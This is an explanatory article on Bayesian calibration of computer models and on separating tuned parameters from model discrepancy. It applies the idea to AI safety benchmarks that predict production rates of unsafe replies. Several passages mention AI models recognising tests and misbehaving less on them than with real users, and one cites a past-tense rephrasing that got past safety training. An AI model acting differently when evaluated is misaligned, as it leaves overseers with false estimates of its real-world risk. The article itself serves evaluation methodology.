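# Separating a benchmark's tuning from its discrepancy with real-world performance

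## What are tuning and discrepancy, and why does a safety benchmark have both?

Engineers and scientists who model a real system on a computer usually have to adjust the model's settings until its output matches measurements. Statisticians call this calibration, or tuning. The discrepancy is the systematic difference between the model's output and reality. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed estimating it as an error term, together with the settings. A tuned model can then match the measurements because its settings are right or because the error term makes up for wrong settings. AI developers face a similar problem when they use a benchmark to predict how often an AI model will misbehave in use. Nobody seems to have published an application of the Kennedy-O'Hagan method to safety benchmarks, so the comparison rests on argument alone.

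Suppose a developer runs a safety benchmark on a new chatbot and finds that 6% of its replies are unsafe. After release, the developer samples real conversations and finds 20 unsafe replies per 100,000. The benchmark rate is 300 times the real-world rate. A gap is expected because the benchmark's writers picked prompts that provoke bad replies. Someone then fits a formula that divides the benchmark score by 300. When the next model scores 3%, the formula gives a prediction of 10 unsafe replies per 100,000.

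Those numbers are invented, but real ones look much the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT-5-series models beside their production rates, meaning the measured frequency of a behaviour in a deployed model's real traffic. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.1, with the ratio worked out in the last column:

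| Category | Benchmark replies labelled unsafe | Production rate per 100,000 replies | Score divided by rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | about 210 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | about 120 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | about 1,300 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |

No single divisor converts the benchmark's rates into the measured ones. Dividing by 300 overestimates the rate for self-harm (24 per 100,000, compared with a measured 5.5) and underestimates it for sexual content (22, compared with 53).

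### Benchmark, field data, tuned parameter, discrepancy

A benchmark here means a fixed set of test prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to predict how a model behaves in deployment. The prompts need not resemble ordinary use. The ones behind the table are real user prompts that OpenAI selected because they had previously led models to misbehave. The raw score therefore can't serve as an estimate of a production rate and has to be converted with a formula.

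Field data are measurements of the real system, such as temperature records for a climate model or behaviour observed in deployment for an AI model. Even these measurements depend on an instrument, which for an AI model is a grader (a person or another model) that labels each reply as showing some behaviour or not. Williams and colleagues say their graders may be imperfect.

A tuned parameter is an adjustable setting whose value someone chooses to match field data. The divisor of 300 is one. Calibration means choosing such values. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which is a different subject.)

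Discrepancy is what remains, systematically, once the settings have values. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, writes the relation as

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is a field measurement, η is the simulator's output under conditions x with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and ε is random measurement error. Taking many measurements averages out the random error but not the discrepancy. For a safety benchmark, the "simulator" is the benchmark together with its formula, and x includes the model under test and the category of behaviour.

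The size of the discrepancy depends on the settings. With a divisor of 300, the self-harm prediction is about 18 per 100,000 too high. Raising the divisor to 1,300 almost eliminates the discrepancy, even though the model, the prompts and the traffic stay the same.

mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a documentation page for users of statistical modelling software, lists sources of discrepancy in physical models: simplified physics, processes the modellers didn't know to include, mismatched scales and approximate solutions to the equations. Benchmarks have their own sources of discrepancy. The prompts differ from what users type, a test may stop after one reply where a real conversation would continue, the grader makes mistakes, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

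The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis by over 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It gives three reasons. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, for instance because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Scores on their own are a poor guide to behaviour in use. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model will fail; for example, researchers have got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

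In one of the report's examples, language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable versions. A formula that takes only the benchmark score as input predicts the same error rate for any two models with the same score. If their actual error rates differ, tuning the formula's slope or divisor can't eliminate the discrepancy.

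A benchmark can make a system look better or worse than it is in practice. Bengio and colleagues mostly describe benchmarks that overstate how useful a system will be. A benchmark of deliberately provocative prompts instead overstates how often the system misbehaves, by a factor of hundreds in the table above.

### What gets tuned in a safety benchmark

At least four things in a safety benchmark are adjustable, and each of them moves the predicted rate.

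- The mix of prompts. If provocative prompts draw unsafe replies 10% of the time and ordinary ones almost never, a benchmark with 60% provocative prompts gives a score of 6%, and one with 30% gives 3%.
- The category weights, which turn separate scores for hate, self-harm and so on into one headline number. A plain average over the nine GPT-5.1 categories that Williams and colleagues list comes to 11.4%. Weighting the same nine scores by how often each behaviour turned up in production gives 16.2%. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, accept that a decision to deploy may need a single weighted number, but warn that aggregation can hide failures that fall on particular groups or settings.
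- The grader's threshold. A grader that assigns each reply a severity from 0 to 1 needs a cut-off above which the reply counts as unsafe, and raising the cut-off lowers the score. Changes to a grader matter in practice: OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's benchmark rates before comparing them with later models', because the graders had changed since the original publication.
- The slope and intercept of the score-to-rate mapping, the fitted formula that turns a benchmark score into a predicted production rate. Dividing by 300 is the simplest kind. A more flexible one is a straight line on logarithmic scales, log(rate) = a × log(score) + b, which OpenAI's researchers fitted separately for each category.

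In OpenAI's work, only the slope and intercept are plainly tuned in the statistical sense, because the researchers chose those values to match production rates. Developers usually choose the prompts, weights and threshold beforehand for other reasons, such as finding the worst behaviour a model is capable of. But a developer who drops some prompts or moves the threshold to make the benchmark match production figures has tuned those too, even if nobody records it as a fit.

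### Four terms from statistics

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. For example, an engineer might think, before opening the logs, that the rate of unsafe replies is probably between 5 and 50 per 100,000.

A posterior is the distribution after the data have come in. Wilkinson and Lanyon (2023), in *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, give the standard rule:

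π(x | y) = π(y | x) π(x) / π(y)

The posterior probability of a value x is its prior π(x) times the probability of the data y if x were true, rescaled so that the total is one. If the engineer finds 20 unsafe replies in 100,000, most of the posterior probability will lie between roughly 12 and 30 per 100,000. For many problems the posterior is sensitive to the choice of prior, which is a serious concern when the data leave x very uncertain.

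A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. It can represent uncertainty about a curve without assuming a formula for it. For example, if a typical Gaussian process describes outdoor temperature through a day, a reading at noon leaves little uncertainty about the temperature at 12:05 but much more about the temperature at midnight. Statisticians often use a Gaussian process to describe an unknown discrepancy because they expect the discrepancy to vary smoothly but don't know its shape.

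A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it uniquely. Someone who steps on a bathroom scale while holding a suitcase learns only the combined weight, and repeating the measurement will never give the weight of the suitcase. Tuned parameters and discrepancy are confounded in the same way when a change in the parameters can be offset by an opposite change in the discrepancy, so that both combinations fit the data equally well.

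### Physical parameters and tuning parameters

Physical parameters have a true value in the world. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, give the example of climate sensitivity and the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat, which researchers have inferred by comparing climate simulations with observations. Tuning parameters have no such value and exist only to make the model work. The best-fitting value of a physical parameter need not be its true value, because a model that leaves something out can often fit the observations better with a wrong value.

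The distinction doesn't sort a benchmark's settings neatly. The mix of prompts roughly has a physical counterpart, since real traffic contains some share of each kind of request, which a developer with access to the logs can measure. Category weights have a counterpart if they represent how often each behaviour occurs, but not if they represent how bad it is. A grader's threshold is a convention, although its error rate at that threshold is a fact. The slope and intercept are tuning parameters. So is the divisor of 300, though it looks like a measurement of how much harsher the benchmark is than ordinary traffic. It may reflect that difference, but it may also include the grader's errors and whatever the model does differently under test.

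### Three purposes of a fit

How much this matters depends on what the fit is for. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) note that people usually calibrate to get better predictions but sometimes want the parameter values for their own sake. O'Hagan splits prediction in two, giving three purposes: predicting within the range of the data (interpolation), predicting outside it (extrapolation), and learning the value of a physical parameter. Wilkinson and Lanyon keep prediction as one purpose and add improving the model. O'Hagan's split is more useful here because discrepancy causes much more trouble in extrapolation than in interpolation.

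His example is a machine that turns effort into work. In theory the work is 0.65 times the effort, where 0.65 is a physical parameter, the machine's efficiency before losses. Friction takes a growing share, so the real output at effort x is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The simulator ignores friction and is a straight line through zero. With unlimited data at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.565.

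The wrong efficiency, 0.565, does almost no harm when interpolating, for example to predict the output at an effort of 3. Between efforts of 0.1 and 4, the line is off by at most about 0.1 units of work, and a correction curve fitted to the leftover errors removes even that.

At an effort of 20, the line predicts 11.3, but the machine produces 6.5. The correction curve can't fix this error because it was learned from data that stop at an effort of 4. A better prediction would require the right efficiency and some knowledge of how friction grows. The estimate of the efficiency is also wrong, which matters to anyone who wanted that number itself. Extrapolating and estimating the efficiency both require separating the parameter from the discrepancy, whereas interpolating only requires their sum to be right.

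We can separate tuning from discrepancy in the invented benchmark in the same way. Perhaps its prompts draw unsafe replies 300 times as often as ordinary traffic does, and the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Alternatively, the prompts may be ones that would draw unsafe replies 600 times as often, but the model recognises many of them as tests and gives half as many unsafe replies as it otherwise would. In either case, the score is 6% and the production rate is 20 per 100,000, so dividing the score by 300 gives the correct rate.

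The formula works under either account as long as the next model recognises tests about as often as the last one. Suppose the second account is true and the next model is better at spotting tests. On the benchmark, it gives a quarter of the unsafe replies it otherwise would, but its behaviour with real users doesn't change. The score drops to 3%, and the formula predicts 10 unsafe replies per 100,000, but users get 20. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real deployment, so such a change between models is quite plausible.

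## How does the Kennedy-O'Hagan method estimate both at once?

Before Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper, people who calibrated a simulator usually treated the best-fitting parameter values as the true ones. In the lecture slides *Uncertainty in Computer Models*, O'Hagan objects that this ignores the remaining uncertainty about these values, and that they are often implausible. This is partly because the parameters have to make up for whatever the simulator leaves out, as with the simulator that ignored friction.

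Kennedy and O'Hagan changed the predictions to include the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and to correct for the discrepancy. They estimate the discrepancy and the parameters from the same field data.

### The equation

The method rests on one equation:

z_i = ρ η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + e_i

One of Kennedy and O'Hagan's own examples gives each term a concrete meaning. In April 1993 an explosion at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material. That September, a helicopter survey measured how much ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, had settled on the ground. In this example the terms are:

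- z_i, a field measurement: the amount of ruthenium at location i.
- x_i, the known conditions: how far the location is downwind of the plant, and how far it is from the centre line of the plume.
- η(x, θ), the simulator: a simple formula for how a plume spreads and settles. Its name is the Gaussian plume model, because the concentration across the plume follows a bell curve. It has nothing to do with Gaussian processes.
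- θ, the tuned parameters: the logarithm of the total amount of ruthenium released, and the logarithm of the deposition velocity, which is the speed at which material settles out of the air.
- ρ, the scale factor: a single number that multiplies the simulator's output.
- δ(x), the discrepancy: a correction that varies from place to place. The plume formula copes badly with shifting winds, rain and hilly ground, so it needs one.
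- e_i, random measurement error: normally distributed, with the same variance everywhere, and independent from one measurement to the next.

The scale factor, ρ, is the least familiar term, and O'Hagan's later version of the equation leaves it out. Higgins, Burge and colleagues (2005) explain its purpose in *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*, a British report on radiation accidents for which Kennedy and O'Hagan ran some of the trials. If a simulator puts the high and low values in the right places but makes the differences between them too large, ρ comes out below 1, and if it makes them too small, ρ comes out above 1. When the measurements contradict the simulator altogether, the fit shrinks the simulator's contribution and the prediction becomes little more than an interpolation between measurements.

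OpenAI's straight-line formula for benchmarks is a simple case of the same equation, with the slope as the scale factor. The intercept could count as either a tuned parameter or a constant discrepancy, and the fitted line would be the same either way.

### Replacing a slow simulator

The method needs the simulator's output at a great many values of θ. The plume formula is quick enough to compute that Kennedy and O'Hagan ran it directly, but other simulators take minutes or hours per run. O'Hagan (2004) points out in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* that even at one second per run, a million runs take 11.5 days. For a slow simulator, the procedure therefore starts by building an emulator, a statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to a limited number of runs.

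An emulator gives a probability distribution for the simulator's output at each input, whereas an ordinary approximation gives only one number. O'Hagan says an emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty at inputs where the simulator has already run, and a plausible value with a realistic range around it at all other inputs. A well-fitted Gaussian process meets both requirements.

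He illustrates this with a function simple enough to check, f(x) = x + 3 sin(x/2), which stands in for a slow simulator. After two runs, the emulator's central estimate is a straight line through the two known points, with a wide band of uncertainty everywhere else. After five runs, the estimate follows the true curve and the band almost vanishes between the points, though it still widens quickly outside their range.

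O'Hagan then uses an emulator to estimate the average output when x is uncertain (normally distributed, with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.2). The true average is 5.966. An emulator built from three runs gives 5.958, with a standard deviation of 0.051. He says the closeness is partly luck, but the standard deviation is a fair measure of the precision. Averaging the simulator's output at randomly chosen inputs would take about 500 runs to reach the same precision.

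This efficiency comes from assuming that the simulator is smooth, so that each run is informative about nearby inputs. A common choice for the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′ is

σ² exp(−β (x − x′)²)

where σ² is the variance and β controls how fast the correlation falls with distance. A small β means a long correlation length, so that outputs stay similar over long distances. If the correlation length is too long, the emulator will be overconfident. O'Hagan recommends checking this by running the simulator at some new inputs and seeing whether the outputs fall within the emulator's ranges.

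When there are several inputs, each has its own β. This helps with large simulators, because the output usually responds strongly to only a few inputs. Two hundred runs cover a 25-dimensional space very thinly, but they can be enough if only five of the inputs matter.

### Priors on the parameters and on the discrepancy

The next step is to choose priors. For Tomsk, Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the two logged parameters normal priors. They took the means from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board and set the variance to 5. This prior is vague, because one standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides the amount released by about nine.

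The method also gives the discrepancy a prior, a Gaussian process. The variance of the process represents the discrepancy's likely size, and the correlation lengths represent how quickly the discrepancy changes from place to place. The Tomsk analysis used separate correlation lengths for the downwind and crosswind directions.

This prior lets the method separate discrepancy from measurement error. If the simulator's predictions are too high at ten neighbouring locations, the fit attributes most of the error to discrepancy, since independent measurement errors would rarely all fall on the same side. If the errors jump up and down between neighbours, the fit attributes them to measurement error. Separating discrepancy from θ is harder. Smoothness alone isn't enough, because a smooth error across the whole map could come from either the wrong amount of ruthenium in the simulator or a fault in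 the plume formula.

The choice of prior therefore matters a good deal, but O'Hagan says that people rarely have much information about the nature of the discrepancy, even though it is a very important part of their uncertainty.

### The joint likelihood and the posterior

The likelihood is the probability of the data for given values of the unknowns. The data are the simulator runs and the field measurements, combined into one list. For any θ, all the numbers in the list are jointly normal under the model, so their probability has an exact formula. Uncertainty about the emulator affects every entry, while discrepancy and measurement error affect only the field measurements.

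When the simulator is cheap, as at Tomsk, the simulator runs drop out and the formula is shorter. Let r be the list of residuals, z_i − ρη(x_i, θ), and let Σ be the covariance matrix of discrepancy plus noise. If the discrepancy has mean zero, the log-likelihood is

−½ log|Σ| − ½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r + constant

Ordinary least squares chooses the θ that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. Under this likelihood, a θ that leaves sizeable residuals can also score well if those residuals resemble a smooth curve of plausible size plus some noise.

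The variances and correlation lengths are also unknown, and there are two ways to handle them. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated them in stages. They first used the simulator runs alone to estimate the emulator's settings, which they then held fixed. Next they used the field data to estimate ρ, the noise variance and the discrepancy's settings, and from then on treated all of these as known. Fitting the parts of a model separately like this is called modular fitting. It saves a lot of computation, but it leaves uncertainty about the settings out of the final answer, so the stated ranges tend to be too narrow.

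Higdon, Kennedy and colleagues used the slower approach in *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction*. They assigned priors to the variances and correlation settings and estimated both together with θ. The priors favoured smooth functions, and favoured a flat discrepancy slightly more than a flat simulator.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. With one or two parameters a computer can calculate it on a grid. With more, people usually draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Higdon and colleagues describe the simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm:

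1. Start from some value of θ.
2. Propose a random change to it.
3. Calculate the posterior density at the proposed value divided by the density at the current one.
4. Move to the proposed value if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Repeat from step 2, often tens of thousands of times.

After an initial period, the values of θ that the algorithm visits are a sample from the posterior. The unknown constant doesn't matter because it cancels in the ratio.

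To predict the real system at a new x, the method averages predictions made with each sampled value of θ. For each θ, it multiplies the simulator's output at x by ρ and adds a discrepancy estimated from the residuals at that θ. The final prediction's uncertainty comes from the spread of these predictions and the remaining uncertainty about the discrepancy at each θ.

### An update by hand

Suppose there is only one measurement, 0.8, and the simulator predicts 1.0 at the same site for some value of θ. If ρ is 1, the residual is −0.2. Suppose also that the discrepancy has a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 0.04, and that the noise variance is 0.01.

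Discrepancy makes up 0.04 of the total variance of 0.05, or 80%. The best estimate of the discrepancy at this site is therefore 80% of the residual, −0.16, and the other −0.04 counts as noise. At a second site, where the discrepancy has a correlation of 0.8 with the discrepancy at the first, the estimate is

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) × (−0.2) = −0.128

If the simulator predicts 1.2 at the second site, the corrected prediction is 1.2 − 0.128 = 1.072. The measurement also reduces the standard deviation of the discrepancy there from 0.2 to about 0.14.

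The correction shrinks with distance from the data. At a remote site where the correlation is 0.05, the estimated discrepancy is −0.008 and its standard deviation is still 0.2. The prediction there is therefore just the simulator's output with a wide margin of error, and it depends heavily on having the right θ.

All of this was for one value of θ, so now take another that lowers the simulator's output by 0.1 everywhere:

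| | Original θ | Alternative θ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator at the measured site | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Residual | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Simulator at the second site | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Estimated discrepancy at the second site | −0.128 | −0.064 |
| Corrected prediction | 1.072 | 1.036 |

The simulator's outputs at the second site differ by 0.1, but the corrected predictions differ by only 0.036, because the discrepancy offsets most of the change. The alternative θ has the smaller residual, so the measurement is more likely under it, but only by a factor of exp(0.3), or 1.35. If the two values were equally probable beforehand, their posterior probabilities are 43% and, for the alternative, 57%, and the averaged prediction is 1.05.

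Without a discrepancy term, the same measurement would favour the alternative by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. Including the term makes the measurement much weaker evidence about θ, while the prediction at the nearby site hardly depends on which value of θ is right.

### The Tomsk results

The helicopter survey covered 812 points, of which about 118 were below the detector's limit. Kennedy and O'Hagan used 695 of the measurements. They fitted the model to small samples of between 10 and 25 and predicted the rest. For comparison, they also fitted the plume formula in the traditional way, choosing the parameters by least squares and adding no correction. O'Hagan gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors on a logarithmic scale. The brackets convert each into the factor by which a typical prediction was too high or too low:

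| Measurements used | Best-fitting plume | Kennedy-O'Hagan method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.82 (2.3) | 0.49 (1.6) |
| 15 | 0.79 (2.2) | 0.41 (1.5) |
| 20 | 0.76 (2.1) | 0.37 (1.4) |
| 25 | 0.66 (1.9) | 0.38 (1.5) |

The correction reduced the error by 40% to 50%. Predictions from ten measurements with the correction were better than those from 25 without it. The formula needed correcting because it produced a narrower plume than the one at Tomsk, even after Higgins and colleagues had adjusted its parameters as a Russian team advised.

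These errors measure only how well the method interpolates within the surveyed area, so they don't test whether it correctly estimated how much ruthenium was released.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's later trials for Higgins and colleagues were less favourable. This time they compared the Bayesian method with a plume formula whose release amount had been refitted by least squares to the same small samples. The Bayesian method was slightly better at the edge of the plume, among points below the detection limit, but slightly worse inside it. Higgins and colleagues attribute this mainly to the method's use of logarithms, which give more weight to the low values at the edge. They add that the plume formula describes Tomsk about as well as it could describe any real accident, which left little room for improvement.

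Plain interpolation between the measurements, with no plume formula, overestimated contamination particularly badly at the edge, because it had few samples there and relied on high values from nearer the centre. The simulator was most useful where measurements were sparse. The edge can matter more than the centre to officials deciding where to restrict food sales, because the limits for contaminated food lay beyond the surveyed area.

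### Very few field measurements

Field data are often much scarcer than at Tomsk. Higdon and colleagues demonstrate the method on three measurements from an invented system with one known input and one tuned parameter. They leave out the scale factor and build up the analysis in stages.

They begin by assuming that the simulator is perfect at the right θ and that they can run it as often as they like. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.25. Three measurements noticeably narrow the range for θ. Limiting the simulator to 20 runs and using an emulator in its place adds very little uncertainty. That would not hold for a simulator with many inputs. In one application with ten tuned parameters and 400 runs, the shortage of runs was a big source of uncertainty.

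They then change the example so that no value of θ makes the simulator agree with the three measurements, and add a discrepancy term. The predictions for the real system remain fairly precise despite the large discrepancy, because the discrepancy is smooth. The simulator runs can therefore provide the shape of the curve, and the measurements can provide its height. But the analysis now gives very little information about θ.

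A large discrepancy doesn't always have this effect. In another invented example, with 60 simulator runs and data generated from a true θ of 0.6, the discrepancy is again large, but the posterior for θ is nearly the same as it would be with no discrepancy. Higdon and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the prior and on the system. An analyst can't tell from a good fit alone which situation applies.

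Higdon and colleagues' particle-accelerator example is closer to the favourable case. The unknown θ consists of ten numbers that describe a proton beam as it enters a line of magnets. The "field data" come from a detailed simulation with 100,000 particles, and the simulator being calibrated is a faster, rougher version with 8,000, so the cause of the discrepancy is known. They could also rule out any smooth discrepancy in the first scan of the beam, because the simulator has not yet moved the particles at that point. The data from that scan depend only on θ and noise, which makes θ easier to learn. The resulting range for θ was rather narrow, though they attribute this to their simple description of the beam, which had the same mathematical form as the one that generated the data.

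Higdon, Gattiker and colleagues later adapted the approach to experiments whose output is an image or the shape of an object rather than a single number.

The 2004-era method worked less well on real measurements of spot welding, in which an electric current melts two metal sheets together. The simulator predicts the weld's diameter from the current, the force pressing the sheets together and their thickness. Its one tuned parameter multiplies the electrical resistance where the sheets touch, which engineers understand poorly. Higdon and colleagues had 120 weld measurements and 47 simulator runs.

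The estimated discrepancy had one sign for sheets 1 mm thick and the opposite sign for sheets 2 mm thick, which suggested that the engineers should look at how the simulator handles thickness. The discrepancy also varied a good deal across conditions, so predictions became uncertain away from the measured conditions.

The posterior for θ was wide and had two peaks, at about 2.7 and 6.4, so the fit did not determine θ. One value implies more than twice as much contact resistance as the other, but each was a plausible explanation of the same 120 welds when combined with a different discrepancy.

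## Why can the data not tell tuning from discrepancy?

The spot-weld fit produced two very different values for the contact resistance, and the 120 welds could not rule out either. Leaving out the scale factor, the model assumes that

reality(x) = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x)

Pick any value of θ and set

discrepancy(x) = reality(x) − simulator(x, θ)

The simulator plus the discrepancy now matches reality perfectly. As O'Hagan points out, unlimited observations would therefore reveal reality's true curve within the range of the data, but θ could still in principle be anything. This is because the data identify only the sum of the simulator's output and the discrepancy, not each one separately.

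His simple machine, which turns effort x into 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) units of work, shows what this means in numbers. The simulator is a straight line, efficiency times effort. Here are three candidate efficiencies, with the discrepancy that each would need:

| | Effort 1 | Effort 2 | Effort 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real output | 0.619 | 1.182 | 2.167 |
| Discrepancy if the efficiency is 0.5 | +0.119 | +0.182 | +0.167 |
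| Discrepancy if the efficiency is 0.65 | −0.031 | −0.118 | −0.433 |
| Discrepancy if the efficiency is 1 | −0.381 | −0.818 | −1.833 |

All three values fit the measurements perfectly. An engineer would reject 0.5 because it requires friction to add work, but that objection comes from knowledge of friction, not from the measurements.

Running the simulator at many settings and comparing each run with the field data doesn't help either. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, split the discrepancy into an intrinsic part, which remains even at the true parameter value θ*, and a parametric part, which comes from using a wrong value:

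δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θ*)

For the machine, α is the loss to friction and β(x) is −x. Someone who believes the true value is θ′ instead of θ* can replace α(x) with α(x) + β(x)(θ′ − θ*), and the formula still gives the same total discrepancy at every x and θ. Li and Xiong can identify θ* only by adding a constraint from outside the data, such as a known average for α.

*Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) compares the problem to spatial confounding. Suppose pollution and asthma both vary smoothly across a city. If a regression includes a flexible term for unexplained differences between neighbourhoods, that term can absorb the effect of pollution. In calibration, the discrepancy is the flexible term, and it can absorb the effect of tuning in the same way.

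### Two unknowns and one sum

A Bayesian analysis still gives an answer for θ, because the priors supply what the data leave out. The smallest case has one θ, one δ and no simulator to speak of. Suppose θ and δ have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and we learn that their sum is exactly 2. If V_θ and V_δ are the prior variances, the posterior for θ has

mean = 2 × V_θ / (V_θ + V_δ)

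variance = V_θ V_δ / (V_θ + V_δ)

With both prior variances at 1, θ has a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The same goes for δ, since it must equal 2 − θ. Now change only the prior variance of δ:

| Prior variance of δ | Posterior mean of θ | Posterior variance of θ | 95% range for θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.35 to 2.15 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.39 to 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.72 to 2.48 |

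The data are the same in every row, so the prior alone determines how the 2 is split between θ and δ. Someone who trusts the simulator more, and so gives δ a smaller variance, gets a larger estimate of θ and a narrower range. If θ is really 0 and δ is 2, the first two ranges include 0 and the narrowest one excludes it.

Measuring the sum more precisely doesn't solve this. If the prior variances are again 1 and each measurement of the sum has a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance after one measurement is 0.67 for both the sum and θ. After ten measurements, it is 0.10 for the sum and 0.52 for θ. After a hundred, it is 0.01 for the sum and 0.502 for θ. The variance of θ drops at first, but it can never go below 0.5.

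### When 200 measurements are worth two

Real calibrations use measurements under many different conditions, and the prior makes some discrepancy curves much less probable than others. The data therefore help determine θ, though often less than one would expect from the number of measurements.

Gu and Wang (2017), in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*, test this with about the simplest simulator possible, one that outputs the constant θ under all conditions. The true θ is 0. They generate 200 noise-free measurements, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, by drawing a discrepancy curve from a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1. Then they compare the log-likelihood of θ = 0 with that of θ = 1, and average the difference over 100 simulated datasets:

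| Correlation length of the discrepancy | Average log-likelihood advantage of the true value |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (the whole range) | 0.93 |
| 1/10 | 3.50 |
| 1/100 | 28.91 |
| Independent measurements | 100.41 |

An advantage of 0.93 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which is weak evidence. Two independent measurements would give an expected advantage of 1, so when the discrepancy varies slowly, 200 measurements carry about as much information about θ as two independent ones. A slowly varying curve with a standard deviation of 1 can easily stay near 1 across the whole range. More measurements between 0 and 1 would trace the observed curve more finely, but wouldn't show whether its height comes from θ or from the discrepancy.

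This test is also generous, because the likelihood used the correct variance and correlation length. In practice, analysts have to estimate or assume both.

The data determine θ better in the bottom rows of the table, where the discrepancy varies quickly. Such a discrepancy goes up and down many times within the range and can't easily match a constant shift, so the data overwhelmingly favour the true θ. More generally, data are informative about θ when changing θ alters the simulator's output in a way that the discrepancy is unlikely to match. The two-line argument at the start of this section allows any discrepancy, but a prior makes some discrepancies improbable, and how well the data determine θ depends on which ones.

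The choice of prior can change which value of θ the analysis estimates. According to *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), the target of the Kennedy-O'Hagan method depends on the covariance function the analyst chooses for the discrepancy. Some statisticians therefore prefer to define the right θ as the one that leaves the smallest discrepancy.

### More data and the wrong efficiency

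The simple machine shows what happens to a physical parameter with a known true value. O'Hagan first fits the straight line with no discrepancy term, as an ordinary regression through zero. He varies the number of measurements and the range of efforts they cover. The true efficiency is 0.65, and the brackets give the standard deviation of each estimate:

| Number of measurements | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
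| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the estimate barely changes as data accumulate, but its standard deviation keeps shrinking. The true value is about 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and about 17 with 91. An analyst who looked only at the standard deviation would think the estimate was improving.

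One entry, the estimate of 0.656 from 31 measurements at low efforts, is almost right, but only by luck. The estimate falls to 0.611 with 91 measurements and settles at 0.605.

The limit depends on the range because friction takes a larger share at higher efforts. The machine produces 0.59 units of work per unit of effort at an effort of 2, 0.54 at an effort of 4 and 0.50 at an effort of 6. A straight line averages these ratios, so its best-fitting slope depends on the range of efforts. If the line were correct, all three columns would converge on the same number, so disagreement between fits from different ranges is a warning sign. But O'Hagan notes that even for this machine it takes a lot of data to see any curvature, so someone with 11 noisy measurements might well accept the line.

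His second example has two parameters. An object placed in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time t as θ₁t exp(−θ₂t), while the real temperature is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). The initial heating rate, θ₁, is really 10. Again he fits the simulator with no discrepancy term, using 91 observations over each of three periods:

| | Times 0.1 to 1 | Times 0.2 to 2 | Times 0.4 to 4 | Truth |
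| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial heating rate | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) | 10 |
| Time of the peak | 5.00 (0.47) | 3.61 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.04) | 2.24 |
| Peak temperature | 19.42 (1.55) | 14.75 (0.38) | 11.85 (0.08) | 12.17 |

Observing for longer improves the estimates of the peak but worsens the estimate of the heating rate, because matching the curve at later times makes the fit less accurate at the start, where the heating rate has its physical meaning. Even with the longest observation period, which includes the real peak, the estimated peak temperature is 4 standard deviations from the true value.

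### Adding a discrepancy term

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term for the simple machine, a Gaussian process with mean zero. O'Hagan reports that the posterior for the efficiency becomes much wider and no longer concentrates on a wrong value as data accumulate. However, it still misses 0.65, and more data don't make it more precise.

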